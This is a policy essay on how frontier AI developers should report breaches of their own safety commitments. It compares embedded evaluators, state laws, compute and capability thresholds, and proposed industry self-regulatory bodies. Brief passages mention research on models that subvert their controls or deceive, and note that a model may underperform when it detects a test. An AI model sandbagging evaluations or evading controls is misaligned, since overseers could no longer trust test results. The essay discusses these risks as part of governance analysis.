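Companies have moved faster than the states. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for a pilot study.

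On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish.

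OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error.
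- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them over time.

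Suppose the engineer in the invented case worked at a company with Apollo's terms and wanted to tell the evaluators about the missed evaluation. If the company had not approved her in advance, Apollo would have to inform it before having a substantive conversation with her. Apollo couldn't publish what she said unless the company formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If the company refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Careful readers could then tell that something was missing without knowing what it was.

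She might also be afraid to approach the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to contact evaluators.

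METR's role at Anthropic seems more likely to reveal a missed evaluation than the work of OpenAI's assessors, because METR has broad access and its findings can cover the company's practices. The assignments of OpenAI's assessors are narrower and mostly concern how models behave and how well the company monitors them. But six people can't read everything at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time just keeping up. It could help to give the evaluators a list of the company's published commitments and ask them to look for evidence that it kept each one.

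### Who pays the auditor?

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. California's SB 813 lets auditors accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. That condition prevents a developer from paying only for a favourable report, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year.

Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation work and has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic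 as a client, but the people who run the joint business would still have reason to worry about a harsh report.

Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests Goodfire has some independence, but it might receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

Non-profits that use their own money avoid the conflict but depend on donors, and few donors could pay for permanent teams at every developer. In a commentary in Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin propose that an industry association or government agency choose and pay the auditors. Thomas proposes funding an AI self-regulatory organisation, including its examiners, through a levy on companies that sell computing power. Those companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten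 to withdraw a large share of the budget.

Pooling the money seems better than having developers pay auditors directly, provided the developer has no say in which auditor it gets. If an industry association chose the auditors, its members might still prefer lenient ones, so a supervisor should be able to reject their choice. The US government would struggle to do all the testing itself on current budgets. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of its main AI testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

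### Who falls outside?

The *coverage* of a reporting scheme is the share of relevant developers and activities that it reaches. Several groups could fall outside it:

- **Non-members.** A voluntary association can't inspect a developer that never joined, however good its rules are.
- **Small and new developers.** A law may exempt them to save them money, or may simply not have caught up with their growth.
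- **Developers of open-weight models.** Anyone can download such a model and change it. The original developer then sees much less of how people use it, and the people who modify it may have made no safety commitments that they could break.
- **Foreign developers.** Their staff, records and executives may be beyond the regulator's reach even when their models are popular in its country.
- **Developers that use a model only internally.** Rules that apply when a company puts a model on the market don't cover them.

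The last gap matters most for the missed evaluation, and Illinois partly addresses it. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's framework must address the risks of internal use. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Thomas goes further by requiring models to pass safety evaluations before a developer's own staff may use them.

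### Compute, revenue or capability

A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply early, because a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before it starts training. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that make up the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but would escape the American states' threshold of 10^26. If better methods made this model as capable as a rival's larger one, the developer would still escape. Compute also measures only training, and some models improve greatly when they use more computing to answer each question.

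Revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford than of how dangerous its models are. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion from investors, earns $50 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In California and Illinois it must report critical safety incidents. But it is not a "large" developer, so it doesn't have to publish or follow a framework, and Illinois doesn't require it to be audited. The $500 million threshold is based on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose sales rise quickly can also spend months above it before the stricter duties apply.

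A threshold based on capability comes closest to the actual risk. It would cover a small biology model that could help make a weapon, even if the model was cheap to train. But somebody has to test the model first, and a developer that skips the test could stay outside the scheme without knowing that the rules apply to it. A model may also show less than its full ability when it detects that it is being tested.

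These weaknesses suggest using compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which duties apply. An outside tester should run at least some of the tests, and the regulator should be able to require one for a smaller model when it has reason for concern. Revenue could then determine how much a developer pays towards the scheme, but not whether it must report a breach.

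### Thomas's rules for membership, foreign firms and open models

Thomas would initially make membership of his self-regulatory organisation compulsory for any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold he says only a handful of models on the market reach. The government supervisor would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The industry body could only advise on these changes, because its members would have an interest in setting the boundary to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that were plainly organised to avoid the rules. This could stop a developer from splitting its work between affiliates, though designated companies would probably go to court.

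Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote. American cloud companies and other businesses could offer access to a foreign model with private weights only after the industry body had certified the version offered in the United States. Thomas admits that a determined person could still reach the model from abroad. He expects the rule to work better for businesses, which he thinks account for most of the use and much of the risk.

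For foreign open-weight models, the duty would fall on the American company that deploys them, because the developer has no reason to cooperate. The supervisor could test popular models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. A company could deploy only a registered model, and would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it hadn't weakened the safeguards or increased the model's dangerous abilities. This would work reasonably well for a bank or hospital with a compliance department, but not for a criminal who runs the model on his own computers and ignores the requirement to make a declaration.

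A larger problem for breach reporting is that certification examines a model, while the missed evaluation was a failure by a company. A foreign developer could break every promise in its safety framework and still have a model that passes the American test. The industry body could require a yearly statement of the developer's own breaches, signed by an executive, for certification. That might work for a company that wants American customers, but not for one that has already published its model's weights and earns nothing from their use.

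For the long run, Thomas prefers Google's idea of reciprocity, under which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. This would avoid duplicate tests, but each government would have to trust the others not to be lenient with their own industries.

### Do these rules protect incumbents?

Smaller developers suspect the largest ones will use safety rules against them. In September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working on a standards body, The Straits Times reported that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

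Fixed costs are part of the problem, as David Sacks has argued about compulsory audits. If an audit costs $3 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.03% of it on the audit, while one with $50 million spends 6%. Thomas replies that the cost is small compared with that of training a frontier model. The same audit would add 1.5% to the costs of a start-up that spends $200 million on training. But his reply holds only if the threshold stays high. Once the supervisor replaces the compute threshold with a capability test, the rules could reach developers whose models were cheap to train.

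Thomas also wants start-ups above the threshold to be members so that somebody represents their interests, which partly answers the complaint about who gets to participate. This doesn't help Cohere, which as a Canadian company would have to obey the rules in the United States without voting on them. Thomas justifies this mainly by pointing out that foreigners can't get American security clearances and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote. Those reasons are weaker for a company from an allied country that wants to comment on a rule about reporting deadlines. The industry body could consult such companies publicly on every draft rule without giving them a vote or access to secret tests.

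A breach report also costs much less than an audit, so the legislature could require every developer above a modest compute threshold to report serious breaches and reserve annual audits for the largest ones. A small developer would have to write a few pages after a serious breach. The law would also need to set a short list of minimum commitments for everyone, so that a small developer couldn't avoid the duty by promising nothing.

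### Reports that cross borders

Developers in different countries may have the same faulty procedure, and their agents can attack computers anywhere. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for sharing incident reports. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reported that he did so at an online meeting with 22 countries and the European Commission. Interested countries would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely.

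Wong wants the pilot to include near misses and to draw on the experience of governments and businesses that use AI models. Most safety information now comes from developers, and reports from users would help check it. The pilot is still only a proposal, and a pilot among willing countries would have the same weakness as a voluntary association, because the countries that most need to share information could stay out.

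The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin argue that both governments first need a reliable way to get the information themselves. No US federal law requires developers to report incidents. China's government has much more power over its companies, but several agencies share the responsibility, and some of them lack technical expertise. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

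Lee and Hedlin want China's internet regulator to set reporting rules and want technical bodies to develop the tests. They think this is especially important because Chinese open-weight models are improving quickly. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI are preparing a framework that would sort models into three groups: safe to publish in full, suitable for gradual release to approved researchers, and on hold until a review is complete. If Chinese developers adopted it, releasing a model that was still on hold would be a clear breach, which a regulator could report to other governments in time to warn users.

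The missed evaluation would be hard to fit into either arrangement because both are for incidents. A government is also unlikely to tell a rival power that one of its own leading companies has an untested model. It could still send a warning that doesn't name the company, like those an industry body would send to its members. Singapore's pilot could allow for such warnings by including failed controls in its common categories.

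## Which reporting designs have been proposed for frontier AI?

In 2026 several people and companies proposed a private body that would set safety rules for AI developers in the United States and check compliance. Most modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for US brokers. FINRA's members must report their own serious violations, but none of the published AI plans clearly includes such a duty. The developer in the invented case could comply with most of these plans without mentioning its missed evaluation.

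### Thomas's two designs

Mark Thomas published the first version of his proposal, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), in April. In his view, competition prevents developers from being careful, because a company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and loses customers. He argued that if Congress made every leading developer join a self-regulatory organization (SRO), they would all face the same rules and none would lose customers by testing properly. Thomas suggested turning the Frontier Model Forum into this SRO, because every leading American developer except xAI already belonged to it.

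He illustrated the idea with a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer must send the SRO the results of further tests before release. If the developer releases the model without doing so, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the SRO does nothing, the government supervisor can sue. But the developer in the invented case never ran the test, so it would have no score to trigger this process.

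In July Thomas published a more detailed design. Examiners would audit a developer's practices, from the choice of training data to the monitoring of released models. If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would try to agree on a fix before formal proceedings began. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and leave suspensions and large fines mainly to the supervisor.

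Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee that could report directly to the SRO's board. An officer could report the missed evaluation this way, and rivals' officers might hear about it within days. But Thomas doesn't require the officer to report anything, and an employer might object to an officer discussing its failures in front of competitors.

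One of his April suggestions could interfere with a reporting duty. He wrote that a new law could give people under investigation protections like those of the Fifth Amendment, which lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves. Congress would have to make clear that these protections don't excuse a company from reporting its own breach.

### Google's attestation and Hassabis's tests

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would have to attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. This comes closer than Thomas's designs to a duty to report breaches, since a developer that knew about the missed evaluation couldn't honestly sign without mentioning it.

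But the attestation is due only before a release. If the engineer discovered the lapse in March and the company released its next model in September, the FARO might not hear of it for six months. If the company released nothing new, the FARO might never hear of it. Google doesn't explain what would happen to a developer that signed a false attestation.

Google also wants yearly audits of whether developers follow their frameworks, which Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described as voluntary. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as the model cards in which companies describe their models, but a model that only staff have used may not have a card. The company could respond to the findings and plan its corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google says incident reporting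 needs a common framework but proposes no triggers, deadlines or recipients.

In his July essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would concentrate on testing. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, models would have to pass it before release in the United States. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

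These tests might catch a dangerous model before release even if its developer had skipped an evaluation, but they would not reveal the omission or reduce the risk during the weeks when only staff used the model. Hassabis also expects developers to help the body deal with critical weaknesses found after release. This too concerns faults in models, so a company could cooperate fully without disclosing that it had broken a promise.

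### From the Bessent plan to a body without a supervisor

Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year and said he was hearing "very positive" noises from the administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe this report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, as does Thomas. Both accounts name the SEC as the supervisor but describe no rules on membership or on reporting breaches.

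The government's effort then stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The order may have been a version of Bessent's plan, but Stan doesn't say so. In a Chinese-language article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. 李 adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

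The three companies have provisionally named their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. They plan for it to write standards for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors and support outside testing before release. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), SAFA would also turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks. This could make a breach much easier to recognise. For example, a common benchmark might have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex before its release.

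SAFA's reporting standards would cover incidents. The published accounts don't mention broken commitments that cause no incident, who would have to join, or what would happen to a member that ignored the standards. By early December, no reliable report had confirmed SAFA's launch.

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents. Companies can abandon a culture more easily than a rule, especially when a report would embarrass them. In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call" that promises early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

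| Proposal | Members | Funding | Board | Supervisor | Sanctions | Reporting of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Companies above thresholds that could include compute, revenue and research spending | Fees from developers | One seat per member, plus independent directors | A new agency | Suspending a model, fines, a ban on operating | No duty to self-report |
| Thomas, July | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, at first | Levy on companies that sell computing power | Elected industry directors and a majority of independent ones | An agency built around the government's AI testing centre | Extra tests and monitoring; suspensions and large fines from the supervisor | No duty to self-report; safety officers can raise risks with the board |
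| Google's FARO | Developers of frontier models, with 10^26 operations as a possible first test | Industry | Independent directors and industry representatives | Possibly the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department | Not set out | Attestation before a release; confidential audit reports |
| Hassabis | Developers whose models pass certain benchmarks | Mostly industry | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Federal, agency not named | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | No duty to self-report |
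| Bessent plan | Not public | Not public | Not public | SEC | Not public | Not public |
| SAFA | Undecided | Not public | Undecided | None | Not set out | Standards for reporting incidents |

### Would the companies that pay control it?

Under most of these proposals, the industry would pay.

 

In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They also warn that FINRA's public directors can develop conflicts of interest over time and stop acting as a counterweight.

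Under this proposal, only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Developers would also have to make a multi-year commitment of funding together with model access, including access to models that only their staff use, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

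Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would move much of that influence into a public process. He accepts that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members needs a strong supervisor and good protection for whistleblowers. His proposed levy on computing power would also help.

His rules for appointing directors are less reassuring. A new independent director would need majority support from the industry directors as well as the independent ones, so the industry could block a candidate it expected to be strict. The independent majority would also be small enough that, on a board with seven independent directors and five from industry, the industry would win a vote by persuading two independents.

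The most important questions for breach reporting are who defines a serious breach and who decides whether the supervisor is told about it. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could run demanding tests and still treat embarrassing reports as minor. If the supervisor wrote both the definition and the rule for when it must be told, there would be less risk of leniency in having the industry fund the staff who read the reports.

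### Can a private body make binding rules?

In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Zac Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI regulator modeled on it would be too. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which also doubts that AI needs this kind of regulation. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, officers who exercise significant federal power must be appointed through a process that involves Congress and either the president, the courts or the heads of departments. FINRA's staff and directors enforce federal law without being appointed this way.

 

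The courts have not accepted this argument so far. The judge who dismissed Alpine's challenge relied on the SEC's control over FINRA, and Thomas would give the SRO's supervisor similar powers. But Thomas also wants only the SRO's board to be able to remove its members, so that a president can't pressure them. Morgan objects to that independence, and a court that agreed could strike down the feature Thomas considers most valuable.

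The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a private regulator under loose government supervision would exercise public power without being accountable to the public, while the approvals and appeals that come with close supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato expects an AI version of FINRA to drift towards government control, as securities regulation did after 1934.

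Cato would therefore split the job among several specialised bodies. One for cybersecurity could answer to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks could answer to the health department. Private experts would write and run tests. Any decision to punish a company, block a model or compel disclosure would be made by an agency or reviewed by one before it took effect.

Under this division, Congress could put the duty to report in law and let an agency enforce it, while the private body only received reports and sent out warnings. The duty would then survive even if a court took away the private body's power to fine. But having several specialised bodies could make it harder to know where to report. If the missed evaluation covered both hacking and biological weapons, the developer would need to tell two bodies, and a general failure to keep track of evaluations might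 seem to belong to neither. A single reporting form could solve this.

### Who could supervise it?

The SEC has more experience overseeing SROs than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He also finds fault with the other candidates, noting for example that a new agency could take years to set up and that the Commerce Department tends to favour industry.

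He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre inside the Commerce Department. CAISI has relevant experts but has been unstable. Stanciuc reported in July that the director's departure had left CAISI without a permanent head (*Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Industry insiders also doubt that it has enough money and expertise to examine the newest models, according to ETV Bharat.

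The SEC's limited technical expertise matters less for handling breach reports than for testing models. An SEC official could check whether a developer had a result for every evaluation it promised and whether it reported any missing result on time. The official would need technical help to judge how much risk the untested model had created, and CAISI could provide that help.

Whoever receives the reports will also have to protect them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Reports on which safety controls had failed, and where, would be nearly as useful to an attacker as that access. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding from the start which findings are public, which stay confidential with the developer and which are classified.

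### Could an ordinary agency do the same work?

Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government agency every advantage of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) by letting it charge the industry, pay high salaries, write rules faster and put industry experts on its committees. He doubts that Congress would, because good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. Congress has repeatedly set up SROs with these advantages, but never an agency with all of them.

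He also argues that an ordinary agency would be less independent, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026) similarly prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

These arguments support letting an SRO write tests more than they support making it the only recipient of breach reports. An agency doesn't need million-dollar engineers to record a report, demand documents and send a warning. The European Commission and California already receive incident reports directly. The concern about independence is more serious, because an administration might protect a developer it liked. If an industry body received the same report, it would at least know what the agency had decided to ignore.

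### The missed evaluation on four routes

None of the proposals includes a clear duty to report breaches, so a fair comparison has to add one. This section assumes that the law, or a voluntary association's membership contract, requires a developer to report a serious breach within 72 hours of discovering it. In the example, the developer's staff have used the untested model since 18 January, and the engineer discovers the lapse on 1 March.

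**Regulator only.** The regulator learns of the breach by 4 March. It can demand the company's records and, if the law allows, fine the company or stop staff from using the model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June proposal for a federal law, could lead to this design. The proposal would write the state laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Those laws contain no duty to report breaches, so Congress would have to add one.

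If the regulator had to pass on warnings within seven days, the rival would hear by 11 March. Under rules like California's, the rival might have to wait for an anonymised summary the following January. The process can also fail if the regulator has too few staff to read the report properly, or if it treats the matter as closed once the late evaluation gives a reassuring result.

**Voluntary association only.** SAFA would be an example of this design if it added broken commitments to its reporting standards. Its staff learn of the lapse by 4 March and can ask every member by 11 March to check for the same gap. They can examine the developer's records only as far as the developer's contract allows, and the strongest penalty they can impose is expulsion. The government and the public may never learn of the lapse.

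The rival may not be a member of the association. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against such a body. If six of eight leading developers joined, and any two of the eight were equally likely to be the developer with the breach and the rival, both would be members only 54% of the time. If the association also sent its warnings to non-members, they would reach the rival 75% of the time, but it would still receive no reports from non-members that had breaches.

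Under dual reporting, the regulator and the industry body both receive the report by 4 March. The regulator can investigate while the industry body warns other developers, and each can notice if the other does nothing. The main danger is that the developer becomes less candid.

Reporting breaches to both an industry body and a regulator can produce more warnings than reporting to an industry body alone, even if developers report somewhat fewer breaches. Suppose, using invented figures, that an industry body turns 80% of the reports it receives into useful warnings and a regulator turns 40%. If they act independently, a report to both produces a warning 88% of the time, because the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If developers would report 70 out of 100 breaches to an industry body alone, that would produce 56 warnings. Dual reporting would produce at least as many if developers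 still reported 64 of the breaches. The advantage shrinks if each recipient leaves the warning to the other. However, a legal penalty for concealment might lead developers to report more breaches than they would to a voluntary association.

**SRO with escalation.** The SRO receives the report by 4 March and can send examiners to the developer. Every leading developer has to be a member, so the rival gets the warning by 11 March. The lapse lasted 42 days, so the SRO must also pass the report to its supervisor if it is required to escalate any control failure longer than 30 days. The supervisor can then impose a heavier penalty than the SRO can.

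If the engineer had noticed the lapse after 20 days, the supervisor would not have heard about it under this rule, even if the model was extremely dangerous. A second condition based on the model's abilities would help, but nobody can apply it until someone has tested the model. The SRO should therefore treat a model as dangerous until it has the test results.

For this case dual reporting works best, followed by the SRO, the regulator alone and the voluntary association alone.

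| Route | Who hears, and when | What they can do | Is the rival warned? | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual reporting | Regulator and industry body by 4 March | Investigate, punish and warn | Probably by 11 March, if the industry body or the regulator reaches it | The developer writes a guarded report; each recipient relies on the other |
| SRO with escalation | SRO by 4 March; supervisor soon after, if the conditions hold | Examine records and punish; the supervisor can go further | By 11 March | The SRO treats the breach as minor; the conditions miss a short but dangerous lapse |
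| Regulator only | Regulator by 4 March | Investigate and punish, as far as the law allows | By 11 March if the regulator must warn others; otherwise perhaps not until the next year | The regulator lacks staff or keeps the lesson to itself |
| Voluntary association only | Association by 4 March | Warn members; expel the developer | By 11 March if it is a member, or if the association also warns non-members | The developer stays silent, resigns or never joined |

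### What the ranking depends on

The three highest-ranked routes all require a law. Until Congress or a state passes one, American developers could set up only the lowest-ranked route, which they could do by contract within months.

Dual reporting also requires a regulator that can understand and act on reports. Sending a copy to an agency with no permanent head and a small budget would add little. In that case, an SRO with its own examiners would be the better choice, provided its members couldn't weaken the definition of a serious breach.

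Dual reporting ranks above the self-regulatory organization (SRO) mostly because of the SRO's escalation rule. If the SRO had to forward every serious breach report immediately, the supervisor would learn as much as under dual reporting, and compulsory membership would make the rival more likely to hear of the breach. The SRO would then rank first, although Congress would have to create it and the courts would have to leave its powers intact.

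The order of the bottom two depends on the purpose of the report. Unlike the association, a regulator can hold the developer to account. If warning the rival mattered more than accountability, the association would rank above any regulator that had no duty to pass warnings on.
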